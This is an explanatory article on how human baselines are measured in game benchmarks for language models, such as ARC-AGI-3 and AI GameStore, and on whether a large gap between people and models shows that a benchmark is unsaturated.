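# Human baselines in game benchmarks for language models, and whether a large gap shows a benchmark is unsaturated

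## What does it mean to call a benchmark unsaturated because people outscore models?

Researchers compare AI systems by running them on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Some benchmarks for language models consist of computer games, and their builders often have people play the same games. If people score far higher than the models, the builders tend to conclude that models can still improve a lot on the benchmark, and that it will therefore keep measuring progress for a while.

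ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as, to the Foundation's knowledge, "the only unsaturated general agentic intelligence benchmark as of March 2026". ("Agentic" refers to systems that act over many steps instead of answering a single question.) The Foundation based this claim on two findings. People had beaten every game on first sight, and the four leading models it tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. Its launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gave the scores as 100% for humans and 0.26% for "Frontier AI".

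Several steps lie between those findings and the word "unsaturated". The paper mostly leaves them unstated, and some are much safer than others.

### The terms

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric that a research community uses as a shared framework for comparing methods. The metric summarizes performance as a single number. In a game benchmark, the games take the place of the dataset.

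A human baseline is a score computed from people's play on the same tasks that models are tested on. The human-model gap is the difference or ratio between that baseline and a model's score. Headroom is the distance between the best current model score and the highest achievable score, and its definition doesn't refer to human performance.

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models or registers their improvement. For example, several leading models score above 90 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that MMLU now does little to tell them apart and that some recent model reports leave it out, though a developer can have other reasons for omitting a test. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark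 saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the ceiling. If the top models are tied well below the ceiling, they call it stagnation. They deliberately leave human performance out of the definition, partly because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and partly because models can pass the human level and still differ from one another.

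A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, where scores are too low to show differences between models. If a class of ten-year-olds took a university physics exam, they would all score close to zero, and the results wouldn't show which of them was best at physics.

A harness is the software that passes observations to a model, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. A language model can't play a game without one, so a game score always measures the model and the harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point about agents in general. Changing the harness can change the score a lot. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns.

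### Why games

Games come with a score, or at least a clear difference between winning and losing. For *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) sampled 7,500 titles from the Apple App Store and Steam. Among the popular ones, they looked for games that had a quantifiable measure of performance, that people could reasonably play within a few minutes, and that didn't demand a lot of specialised knowledge (which ruled out poker, for instance). A language model then rebuilt 100 of them as simple browser games, and people tested and corrected the results.

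People and models can also play the same game and receive scores in the same units. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player needs to finish a level. Only actions submitted to the game count, so neither a model's internal reasoning nor a person's thinking time affects the score. For Ying and colleagues, comparison with people is nearly the whole purpose, because people design games for other people to learn and enjoy, which makes existing games a rough sample of what people can learn.

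A newly designed game is also unfamiliar to everyone who plays it, whereas a model may have seen the answers to an exam during training. The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio for this purpose and asked for games unlike existing video games and unlike each other. Its developers checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If so, the games were probably too similar. The games also contain no letters, numbers, recognisable objects or conventions such as green for "go". The AI GameStore games are less novel because they adapt popular titles that some players and probably all of the models know something about, but Ying and colleagues keep 90% of their versions private.

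### The inference, step by step

Written out, the reasoning from a human lead to an unsaturated benchmark goes like this:

1. People play the games and reach a score H.
2. So H is reachable, and the tasks that lead to it are not broken.
3. The best model scores M, far below H.
4. So model scores can still rise, at least from M to H.
5. So the benchmark can still measure progress.

This reasoning predates game benchmarks for language models. *Human vs. Muppet* (2019) estimated human performance on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, to find out which tests still had substantial headroom. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) noted that models had passed non-expert humans on GLUE, "suggesting limited headroom for further research", so they built a harder successor.

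If a wide gap between people and models shows that a benchmark is unsaturated, the same is true of any benchmark with such a gap, and the Foundation needs separate evidence for the word "only" in its claim. The best model that Ying and colleagues tested on their 100 AI GameStore games reached 8.5% of the median human score. By that reasoning, AI GameStore could also fairly have been called unsaturated.

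### Why human success counts for so much

The second step is the strongest part of the argument. A low model score is ambiguous by itself, because the model may lack the ability or the task may be impossible. Anthropic's engineers write that with frontier models, a 0% pass rate over many trials is usually a sign of a broken task. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. The grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs and a move to a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. In a benchmark from the evaluation group METR, the instructions for several tasks set a threshold to reach, but the grader required models to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions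 lost points.

Before those repairs, both benchmarks would have looked harder than they were. Anthropic's remedy is a reference solution, a known working answer that passes the grader and so proves the task solvable. A person who beats a game provides one. If someone who has never seen the game finishes it, the controls work, the win condition triggers, the time allowed is enough, and a newcomer can work out the goal from what is on the screen. A developer's own winning run would show that the controls work and the win condition triggers, but not that a newcomer can work out the goal, since the developer already knows it.

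The proof needs very few people, because a single success is enough to show that success is possible. ARC-AGI-3 asks for slightly more. About ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them, independently, completed every level on their first encounter. Games that fell short went back to their developers, who studied replays to see where players got stuck. The margin was sometimes thin: ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists one public game that 2 of 14 players beat and another that 2 of 12 beat. Those are poor figures if the question is whether an ordinary person can beat the game. For solvability they are fine. (It also follows that "humans can solve 100% of the games" is guaranteed by the admission rule. The Foundation removed or revised whatever people couldn't solve.)

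Earlier ARC benchmarks relied on the same kind of evidence. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, at least two non-experts solved each task.

Human success shows that a game works through the interface people used, typically a screen and a keyboard, but a model may receive the same game as a grid of colour codes or a series of still images. A fault in the model's harness would not affect the human result. Human success also doesn't show whether scores above H are possible.

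### Gap and headroom in an invented game

Suppose a game gives players ten minutes in a dark maze with 100 lanterns and awards one point for each lantern they light. The builders test some first-time players and use a typical score, 40, as the human baseline. The best model scores 10. The table shows how changing one thing at a time affects the gap and the headroom.

| Situation | Human baseline | Best model | Highest reachable score | Gap | Headroom |
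|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game as described | 40 | 10 | 100 | 30 | 90 |
| A better model appears | 40 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| The builders switch to practised players | 90 | 10 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| A bug seals off 55 lanterns | 40 | 10 | 45 | 30 | 35 |

The better model closes the gap, but scores can still rise by 60 points. Switching to practised players more than doubles the gap without any change to the game or the model. The bug removes most of the headroom, but this doesn't show up in the gap because first-time players never got far enough to notice the bug. The baseline does provide a lower bound on headroom. If people really have scored 40 and the best model is at 10, the headroom is at least 30.

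On ARC-AGI-3, the gap between models and people is nearly the same as the headroom left on the scale, so the distinction is easy to miss. A score of 100% means human-level efficiency on every level, and the total can't go higher, so a model at 0.5% is 99.5 points below both the human baseline and the maximum. AI GameStore sets the median human at 100 on each game but lets model scores run up to 10,000, so a model that matched people could in principle keep improving its score. SuperGLUE eventually produced a real case of the second row. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) records a Microsoft model at 90.3 against a human baseline of 89.8. The gap had closed with almost ten points of the scale remaining, and no one could tell from the human baseline how many of those points were reachable.

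### What the later steps take for granted

Steps 3 to 5 require more than a working game. First, people and models have to play under comparable conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) asks for the same instructions, response format and access to tools. ARC Prize says it gave people and models the same prompt and told both which actions were available. In AI GameStore, both get 120 seconds of game time, but people play continuously, while the harness pauses the game every second so that the model can plan its next moves. If differences like these cause much of the gap, step 4 still holds, because scores can still rise. Step 5 is less secure, because some of the rise would come from better harnesses rather than from progress in the models.

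The score also has to reflect the skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines benchmarks partly by the tasks or capabilities that people take them to represent, and a builder can be wrong about what a benchmark represents. Players can score well by luck, so the ARC Prize Foundation required that a player choosing moves at random should beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some leniency for the easy opening levels. Speed can also raise scores. Ying and colleagues found a handful of easy games on which models beat the median person because a simple strategy carried out quickly was enough. A high score on those games is weak evidence of planning or learning.

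The size of the gap also depends on whose score H is, as the lantern game shows. H could be the average score of some paid volunteers, the best score among them, or the score of experts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Without these details, a reader can't tell what it would mean for a model to close the gap.

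The last assumption is that models spread out along the scale, and human scores give no evidence of this. In the AI GameStore results, the differences between the top six of seven models were not statistically significant, even though all of them scored more than 90% below the median person. Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation, since the benchmark could not rank the best models despite the room above them. At launch, the four models on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard were within 0.4 percentage points of each other. Such a benchmark can measure progress only if scores rise gradually from the bottom as models improve. Scores might instead stay near zero through several real improvements and then jump, and a human score of 100% is compatible with either pattern.

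## How is human play measured for a game benchmark?

Benchmark builders find their human players in very different ways. Some invite members of the public to a testing centre or hire workers online. Others recruit a few skilled players, play the games themselves, or download records of games that people have already finished. They tend to report all of these results as "human performance". But people who get two minutes with a game will usually score lower than people who have worked on it for months, so the choice of players can widen or narrow the gap between humans and a model even if the model's score stays the same.

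### Paid sessions in a testing centre

ARC Prize believes that its study of human play for ARC-AGI-3 is the largest of its kind for an AI benchmark. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the grid changes until they act, so fast reflexes don't help. Every game has at least six levels. The first is deliberately easy because players get no instructions and have to work out how to win by trying things and watching what happens. Later levels combine rules that players discovered earlier. In one public game, two of the eleven players never got past the second level, while most of the others finished the game, which suggests that finding the rules was harder than applying them.

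The designers aimed for games a person could finish in about 20 minutes. They published 25 of the 135 games and kept the other 110, which are harder, for testing models.

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The Foundation ran 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. For ARC-AGI-2 it had tested hundreds of people at a time, two or three months apart, which was too slow for developers who wanted to know within days whether people understood a new game. Participants played a sequence of games, with a prompt to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and a hard limit of 30 minutes. They had one attempt at each game and couldn't return to levels they had finished, but they could restart the current level at any time. Each participant received between $115 and $140 for the session, plus $5 for each game solved.

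The Foundation excluded the sessions of a few participants who rushed through the games with little effort. It also counted an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions and less than 30 minutes. These rules probably explain part of the gap between the average of about nine games per session that the paper reports and the 2,893 attempts by 486 people, which is only about six each. The recorded play adds up to 427.9 hours, or 53 minutes per person. Some play is therefore missing from the data, and it is unlikely to be a random sample, since someone who gave up on a game after 20 moves, for example, was not counted as having failed it.

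The Foundation's own sources also differ on the number of participants. The paper reports 486, while ARC Prize's post about the study reports 458, and neither explains the difference. One count may leave out the low-effort players or stop at an earlier date, but these are guesses. The discrepancy of about 6% matters little for the scores, because each game's baseline depends on the ten or so people who played it.

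This design gives good evidence about first-run play, a player's only attempt at a game they have never seen before. The candidate games were new, so players had little chance to practise them, although the Foundation released three games publicly in a 2025 preview and gave some outside teams early access. Players also solved the games without external tools. The recordings show every action, so researchers can see how much of a player's effort went into exploring. The main drawback is the cost. If each of the 486 people attended one session at about $130, the base fees alone came to about $63,000.

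The official baseline comes from first attempts, and the sessions don't measure how well people would play after an hour with the same game. The Foundation also estimates an "optimal playthrough" for each game, which is the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands it.

### Crowd workers online

AI GameStore's games are much closer to what people play on their phones. Ying and colleagues adapted titles such as Angry Birds and Water Sort, a puzzle in which players pour coloured liquids from tube to tube. The games use only the keyboard and have several levels of increasing difficulty, and the score rises as the player progresses. The team classifies 45 of them as real-time games or games that depend on quick reactions, and 55 as puzzles or turn-based games with little time pressure.

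The team hired 106 people through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid study participants. Each person played ten randomly assigned games for 120 seconds each and never returned to a game later. Players could restart within the 120 seconds, so they could learn from a loss and try again. The study produced 1,060 episodes, between ten and eleven per game on average. Play totaled about 35 hours, less than a tenth of the playing time recorded for ARC-AGI-3.

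Random assignment is a strength because players couldn't pick the games they expected to be good at. The authors played the games themselves to find bugs and suggest fixes, but the scores come from people who had no part in making the games.

The weak point of this baseline is that each episode lasted only two minutes. On the ten public games, people made steady progress throughout the episode, so a longer one would probably have produced a higher baseline. Ying and colleagues want to compare people and models on an equal amount of game time, and a short episode is fine for that. It is a much weaker measure of how well people can play these games, because the median player in the study had barely started.

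### A small panel of experienced players

Some games take too long to learn, or are too unusual, for a quick test on strangers to be informative. In one such game, "turtle soup", one person describes a strange situation, such as a man who goes down a playground slide and is horrified by what he sees, and the players work out the hidden story by asking yes-or-no questions. In *What to Ask Next?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) built TurtleSoup-Bench from 400 of these puzzles in Chinese and translated them all into English. They took 300 from online puzzle communities, favouring popular ones, and had five experienced designers write the other 100.

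Four people with extensive experience of the game played all 400 Chinese puzzles to set the human baseline. The paper does not specify whether each person played all 400 or they divided the puzzles up. After each puzzle, the player wrote a summary of the hidden story. The language model DeepSeek-R1 judged the summary against the true story, as it did for the models' summaries. The human scores ranged from 67.87 to 75.06 out of 100 across six categories. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 13 points lower on average.

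Using the same judge for people and models is a good decision because it keeps the researchers' opinions of human answers from influencing the score. Any strictness in the judge also affects both groups, though perhaps not equally, since people and models write differently. Experienced players know how to ask useful questions, so confusion about the rules is unlikely to explain a low score.

However, people who have played a lot of turtle soup may have seen some of the 300 popular puzzles before. The panel scored lowest on the 100 new puzzles, 2 to 7 points below the other categories. The players could have remembered some of the older stories, but the authors also wanted the new puzzles to be more challenging, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

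The English half of the benchmark has a bigger problem. No one on the panel played it, yet Zhou and colleagues compare the models' English scores with the panel's Chinese scores. In a category called "Constant Change", Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 8.93 points below the panel in Chinese and 32.19 points below it in English. The authors suspect that translation made the puzzles harder and removed some of their cultural meaning. If so, people would probably have scored lower in English too.

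The description of the human study also doesn't state whether the panel got the same hints as the models. The software told a model whenever one of its questions touched on a clue that experts had marked as important. Switching these hints off in a test with DeepSeek-R1 lowered its score from 57.14 to 46.73, so whether the panel had them could matter almost as much as the gap between the panel and the best model.

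### The researchers as players

Clembench is a collection of word and picture games that language models play in conversation. In one, a player describes a word without using it or certain related words, and a partner guesses it. In another, a player describes one of three small pictures so that the partner can pick it out. A program passes messages between the players and checks that they follow the rules.

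In *clembench-2024*, Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2024) played the games themselves to test an earlier suspicion that people would score near the ceiling. They arranged the pairs so that nobody played a game whose words or pictures they had helped create. They played 10 to 15 episodes of each game and scored 72 on Wordle, 80.5 on the word-description game, 95.2 on a drawing game and 100 on the picture game, an average of 86.93.

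Beyer and colleagues called this number "human expert performance" rather than average performance because they had all come to know the games well while working on the paper. They also took the human lead as evidence that the benchmark was not yet saturated.

A year later, *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025), co-written by several of the original players, described the same experiment differently, as a "user study" with "participants". It reports that OpenAI's o3-mini, with 82.23, trails "average human performance" of 86.93. A reader who saw only the later paper would reasonably assume that 86.93 came from ordinary users. Ordinary users could well score lower, in which case o3-mini may already have matched or beaten them.

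The later comparison is also better because it uses the same games for humans and models. In 2024, Beyer and colleagues compared a human average of 86.93 on only four games with a top leaderboard score of 58.30. The leaderboard score covered more games and also fell whenever a model broke the formatting rules, so some of the 29-point gap came from calculating the two scores differently.

Playing one's own benchmark is quick and free, and it is a good way to find out whether high scores are possible. The authors' score of 100 on the picture game shows that they are possible there. But Beyer and colleagues also conclude that the games are "not particularly challenging for human players", and their results can't support that. Authors have months of practice, understand the scoring rules, and have an interest in the outcome, since a high human score makes the benchmark look more useful. There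 is no sign that this affected anyone's play, and the pairing rule was a sensible precaution, but a few outside players would have removed the doubt.

### Records of games people had already played

Another option is to use records of games people have already played instead of recruiting players. In the board game Concept, one player picks clues from a fixed set of 118 ("building", "metal", "blue") to convey a word or phrase, and the others guess what it is. In *Do You Get the Hint?*, Gevers and Daelemans (2025) took records of 100 completed games in each of four languages from the website Board Game Arena. The English games contained 1,103 usable rounds, each with one concept to guess.

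People found the answer in about 92% of the English rounds. The researchers then had seven language models guess from the human clues, and the best model found the answer 35% of the time.

Records like these have several advantages. The players chose to play and nobody was watching, so they had their own reasons to try. They also didn't know that anyone would compare them with a machine. The records provide a thousand rounds per language, which would be expensive to collect in a laboratory.

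The drawback is that the researchers had no control over the conditions. People on the website could keep guessing as long as they wanted, while the models got ten guesses per round in the main test. People solved 63% of rounds within ten guesses. With the same limit for both, the gap would shrink from 57 percentage points to 28, which is still large but only about half the headline gap.

A round of Concept can also have several guessers and is recorded as solved when any one of them gets the answer, so the 92% may partly reflect people pooling their ideas, while each model guessed alone. The human clue-givers also watched the wrong guesses and adjusted their clues to suit the people making them. Gevers and Daelemans tried to reproduce this by giving the models the clues step by step, together with the wrong guesses people had made, but the clues still responded to those people's mistakes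 rather than the models' own. The models did worse in that version, and the best found 31%.

Gevers and Daelemans describe the players as non-experts, but they removed player identities and statistics from the data, so other researchers can't separate newcomers from regular players. They argue that practice matters little because the game has 990 concepts per language and players rarely see the same one twice. This keeps players from memorising the answers, but they can still get better at reading clues, which is most of the skill. Gevers and Daelemans also kept only completed games. Struggling groups may have been more likely to quit, and their failures would then be missing.

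### People playing against models

All of the studies so far give people and models the same task and compare their scores. In a two-sided game, people and models can also play each other. *RuleSmith* (2026) uses language models to balance the rules of a game so that neither side has an unfair advantage. Its test case is a strategy game on a 7-by-7 board, in which an empire that farms and trains soldiers fights fast-moving nomads.

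Three participants played 120 games against two small language models, with about 2 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers randomised which side the person played and which model they faced, and didn't tell them which model it was. People won 55 of 60 games against the smaller model and 48 of 60 against the larger one. They also played 60 games against each other. The researchers wanted to find out whether rules tuned on models stayed fair when people played, and the results were consistent with that. The empire side won 45% and 43% of the games against the two models and 53% of the games between people.

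The main text calls the players "participants" and gives no background on them. If the three players split the 120 games against the models equally, each played about 40, plus more against one another. By the end, they were experienced at a game that almost no one else had seen. The paper warns against treating such games as independent samples from a broad population.

A win rate is easy to understand, but it only has meaning relative to the opponent, so it isn't a human baseline in the sense used here. Winning 80% of games against a weak model shows that these three people were better than that model, but not how good they were or how much better anyone could be. Their win rate would fall against a stronger model even if they played just as well.

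### The six studies compared

| Benchmark | Who played | Conditions | Experience with the game | Main weakness as a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 paid members of the public (458 in ARC Prize's post) | Supervised 90-minute sessions, one attempt per game | None, by design | People who gave up early may be missing |
| AI GameStore | 106 Prolific participants | Online, ten games each, 120 seconds per game | None with the adapted version, possibly some with the original | Very little time to learn |
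| TurtleSoup-Bench | 4 experienced players | 400 Chinese puzzles, judged automatically | Extensive, and perhaps with some of the puzzles | No human scores in English |
| Clembench | The authors | 10 to 15 episodes per game | Extensive | Says little about ordinary players |
| Concept | Users of a board game website | 100 completed games per language, unlimited guesses | Unknown | Different guess limits for people and models |
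| RuleSmith | 3 participants | 120 games against models, 60 against each other | Grew during the study | Result depends on the opponent |

### Instructions and practice

The ARC Prize Foundation took the most care to give human players and models the same information. The prompt it gave to both begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It told neither that this was a test by ARC Prize. Withholding the purpose is useful with human players, because someone who knows they are being compared with models might try unusually hard.

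The same instructions don't give people and models the same knowledge. An adult who is told "you are playing a game" has usually played some before, and expects levels, lives and obstacles. The Foundation's rules against cultural symbols and copies of existing games don't remove that background knowledge.

Instructions matter more when playing time is short. In a two-minute AI GameStore episode, a player who takes 30 seconds to work out what the space bar does loses a quarter of the playing time. A poor explanation of the controls would lower the human median and make the models look better by comparison. Ying and colleagues have published the instructions they gave participants, along with their code, so others can check for this.

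A rule of one attempt per game prevents people from practising that game, but they still get used to the format. By their sixth ARC-AGI-3 game, participants had presumably noticed that the first level is easy and that later levels reuse its rules. In AI GameStore, people may arrive with practice from the original titles. Someone who has played Angry Birds, for example, already knows to aim above the target. Ying and colleagues asked 25 other participants to compare the ten public games with clips of their sources, and they rated the similarity of the mechanics at 86 out of 100, against 17 for unrelated games.

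Whether a baseline should use practised players depends on its purpose. Practised players spoil the comparison if a benchmark is meant to measure how fast someone learns an unfamiliar game, as ARC-AGI-3 is. They are the better choice for finding out how high scores can go, because beginners rarely get near the limit. It is a mistake to collect one kind of score and interpret it as the other, as happened with clembench.

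### Fatigue, pay and effort

Unlike models, people get tired as they play more games. ARC-AGI-3 participants spent up to an hour and a half working out the rules of unfamiliar games, but the paper doesn't discuss fatigue or compare early games with late ones. If people did get worse towards the end, the baseline understates what a rested person can do. Fatigue is less of a concern for AI GameStore, which required only 20 minutes of play, and more of a concern for TurtleSoup-Bench, where each person would have had 100 puzzles even if the work was divided equally. Benchmark builders can reduce the problem by shuffling the order of the games, so that no game always comes last, and by reporting scores by position in the session.

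Pay has subtler effects. ARC-AGI-3 participants received a fixed fee of about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved. The fee made up most of their earnings. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes, so someone who solved every game at that pace would finish 11 in a session and earn $55 in bonuses. But the bonus was the same for easy and hard games, so a participant who spent 20 minutes on a hard game could have earned twice the bonus by solving two easier ones in that time.

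The Foundation excluded the sessions of participants who abandoned difficult games to try a larger number of easy ones. These participants seem to have understood the incentive, since skipping hard games is a sensible way to earn more when every game pays the same, though the Foundation thinks they misinterpreted it. Excluding them is defensible if the goal is to measure what players can do when they try. However, the paper gives no numerical rule for deciding who counted as low-effort, so another team couldn't repeat the exclusion exactly.

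A milder form of the same behaviour probably remains in the data. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than 5.9 minutes, although the limit was 20 minutes. Many of these players must have quit voluntarily, and some would presumably have solved the game if they had kept going. A failed attempt in this study is therefore often weaker evidence that the player couldn't solve the game than a failure after half an hour of trying.

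ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on the number of actions, but participants got the same $5 bonus however many they used. A few still restarted levels they had already worked out so that they could finish them more efficiently. If the bonus had rewarded using fewer actions, people would probably have used fewer, and models would have faced a tougher baseline.

The AI GameStore paper doesn't give a rate of pay or mention a bonus for high scores. Each game lasted exactly 120 seconds, so participants couldn't finish sooner by rushing, a common problem in online work. But if the pay was flat, they had no financial reason to try hard. People who played Concept on Board Game Arena weren't paid, so payment couldn't distort their choices. They presumably cared about the game, but people who like this kind of puzzle may also be unusually good at it.

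### Workers who may use AI

Some people hired online to measure human ability may ask an AI for help, and the AI GameStore paper doesn't describe any check for this. It was probably not a serious problem in that study. Many of the models needed at least 20 minutes to get through two minutes of play, and the game paused for the models but not for people, so a worker who sent screenshots to a chatbot would have run out of time. The advice would also have been bad, since every model scored less than a tenth as much as the median person.

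Slow, turn-based games offer no such protection. An ARC-AGI-3 game waits for the player's next move, and by September 2026 a model with a suitable harness could match the human baseline on it. If the Foundation collected its human data online today, a participant with the right software could have a model play the game and collect the bonus. AI help lowers the human score if the model is weak and raises it if the model is strong. When many participants rely on the same models that the benchmark is testing, the gap shrinks because the human scores partly measure those models too.

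Supervised sessions avoid the problem, but they cost more and leave fewer places to recruit. Researchers who run studies online can at least record the play and look for suspicious patterns, such as a long pause before every move. Ying and colleagues kept full recordings, so they or others could run such a check. The Concept data would be harder to check because Gevers and Daelemans removed the timing information when they anonymised it.

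## Which players does the human score represent?

Twelve members of the public tried sp80, one of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Two completed all six levels, but the median player completed only two. A benchmark's builders could base a human score either on the fact that people can solve this game or on the fact that most people who tried it got stuck.

At least five quantities go by the name "human performance". The table applies them to sp80, using the results that ARC Prize published.

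| Quantity | Whose play it reflects | Result on sp80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempt | Everyone who played | 17% of attempts finished the game |
| Median player | The middle of everyone who played | 2 of 6 levels |
| Median completer | The middle of those who finished | 6 of 6 levels |
| Best player | The strongest single result | 6 of 6 levels |
| Share of tasks that someone solved | Whoever in the group succeeded, task by task | Solved |

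The median completer has finished the game by definition, so their score is only useful for measuring how many actions or how much time finishing took. The "best player" may not be a real person. For each game, *ARC-AGI-3* reports a "best first-run playthrough" that combines the lowest action counts from each level, even when different people achieved them.

Researchers who test a model on several benchmarks may report several of these quantities together. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a visual harness for models, compares them with a "human reference" on each benchmark. This is the median completer on ARC-AGI-3, but on AI GameStore it is the median of all participants, including those who made almost no progress. On the game benchmark GameWorld, it is the novice of two computer science graduate students, and on a set of visual puzzles it is the average accuracy of 16 adults with university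 degrees. The paper's appendix explains these differences clearly, but a model that reached 90% of the human reference on two of these benchmarks would have come close to two different kinds of player.

### How many people finished the ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC Prize calls ARC-AGI-3 "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people solved each game. Its table for the 25 public games lists 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 attempts and had a low success rate. Giving each game equal weight raises the average completion rate to 45%.

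The games differ a lot. These six show the range:

| Game | Attempts | Finished | Levels in the game | Levels completed by the median player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| lf52 | 11 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| su15 | 13 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

On 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished, so the median player did not. ARC Prize says that five or more people beat the typical game, which is true of 16 of the 25.

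An unfinished attempt can still include a lot of successful play. Two of fourteen people finished bp35, but at least ten completed six or more of its nine levels. On lf52, eight of eleven people completed nine levels, and four of them then failed on the tenth. The success rates of bp35 and sp80 are almost the same, although most people understood bp35 well enough to complete most of it, while most never got far in sp80.

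*ARC-AGI-3* reports 1,614 completed levels on the public games. If every player had finished, the total would have been about 2,540, so players completed roughly 63% of the available levels. Those who didn't finish a game still completed almost three levels on average. The average attempt scores 63% if partial progress counts and 42% if only finished games count.

Both figures probably overstate how people did on the hidden games, which are harder. The Foundation has published attempt-by-attempt results only for the public games, but the official model scores come from hidden ones.

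LessWrong user momom2 complained in *momom2's shortform* that the Foundation defines human performance as 100% and doesn't analyse what an average person would score. Reading values off the paper's graphs with help from Claude, momom2 estimated that average at 40% to 80%. The upper end looks too high, since an average participant would probably score below 63% on the public games. The official formula gives no credit for unfinished levels and extra weight to late ones, which people tend to miss.

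### Players who got stuck

ARC Prize sets the official baseline for each level at the upper median of the action counts from people who completed it. People who never completed the level are excluded. If four or five people completed it, the baseline is the third-lowest count.

Suppose ten people try a level. Four complete it, in 30, 40, 50 and 60 actions, and the other six give up. The baseline is 50. A model that completes the level in 80 actions falls short of the human baseline, even though it did better than six of the ten people. If the ranking placed the six who gave up behind everyone who finished, the people in the middle would be ones who never completed the level.

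The human baseline probably represents better players on later levels, which also count most towards the score. Nearly everyone completes the first level of most games, so its baseline describes a fairly ordinary player. The last level's baseline comes only from people who completed all the earlier levels. On the last level of sp80 there were two such people, and the baseline is the slower one's result.

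Leaving out the players who got stuck therefore makes the baseline stricter and the gap wider. It also means that a model that reaches the baseline has done better than it may sound. In its post on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize correctly defines the baseline as the median among players who completed the level, but its summary states that Astra used fewer actions than "the median tested human" on 96% of levels. On those levels, Astra beat the median player who completed the level, which is harder than beating the median person tested, because most people tested on a hard game never completed its last level.

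AI GameStore avoids this problem because its median includes everyone who played a game, whatever they scored. If Ying and colleagues had counted only people who got past the first few levels, the human baseline would have been higher and the gap between humans and models even larger.

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collected 144 successful playthroughs of the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 64 participants, who were asked to think aloud as they played. The recordings can show how people work out the rules of a game, but not how often they fail to. Each participant was supposed to complete three games, which would make 192 attempts, but the 64 may not include people who solved nothing, so the success rate may be lower than 144 out of 192.

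### The scoring revision of April 2026

At launch, the Foundation used a different human baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The Foundation left out the best player to avoid basing the score on an outlier, but still wanted a competent player as the reference. It capped the score for each level at 100%, so a model got no extra credit for using fewer actions than the baseline.

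ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the median player replaced the second-best player as the human baseline on each level, and the maximum score per level rose from 100% to 115%.

ARC Prize gave a reason for each, drawing on nearly a million sets of results that people had submitted on the public games. First, luck affected the results. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which option was better, and the wrong one made the lowest action count impossible to achieve. With a baseline as strict as the second-best player's result, one unlucky choice could dominate the score. Second, a player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%, because the extra efficiency on the good levels did not raise the score.

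Both reasons are sensible, but the switch to the median can't have affected all levels equally. If the old rule also ranked players level by level, the baseline moved from second place to sixth on a level that ten people completed, but stayed at second place on a level that two or three completed, since the upper median of two or three players is the second-best. Five of the 25 public games had only two or three finishers, so on the last levels of those games, one person's luck affects the baseline as much as it did before.

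The higher cap also changed the meaning of a perfect score. ARC Prize's post describes 100% as matching or beating the human baseline on every level of every game. The new rule was meant to let a player make up for a weak level with strong ones. Astra scored 98.6% in the run in which it beat the baseline on 96% of levels.

ARC Prize puts the combined effect at half a percentage point, for people and models alike. That is small on a scale of 100, but more than the best models were scoring at the time. The Decoder's launch report gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 0.25%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4. The April version of *ARC-AGI-3* gives it 0.50%, ahead of both. The more lenient rule may have contributed to this, but it can't explain why GPT 5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20% in the same period, so something else must have changed too.

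### Keeping only the games that people solved

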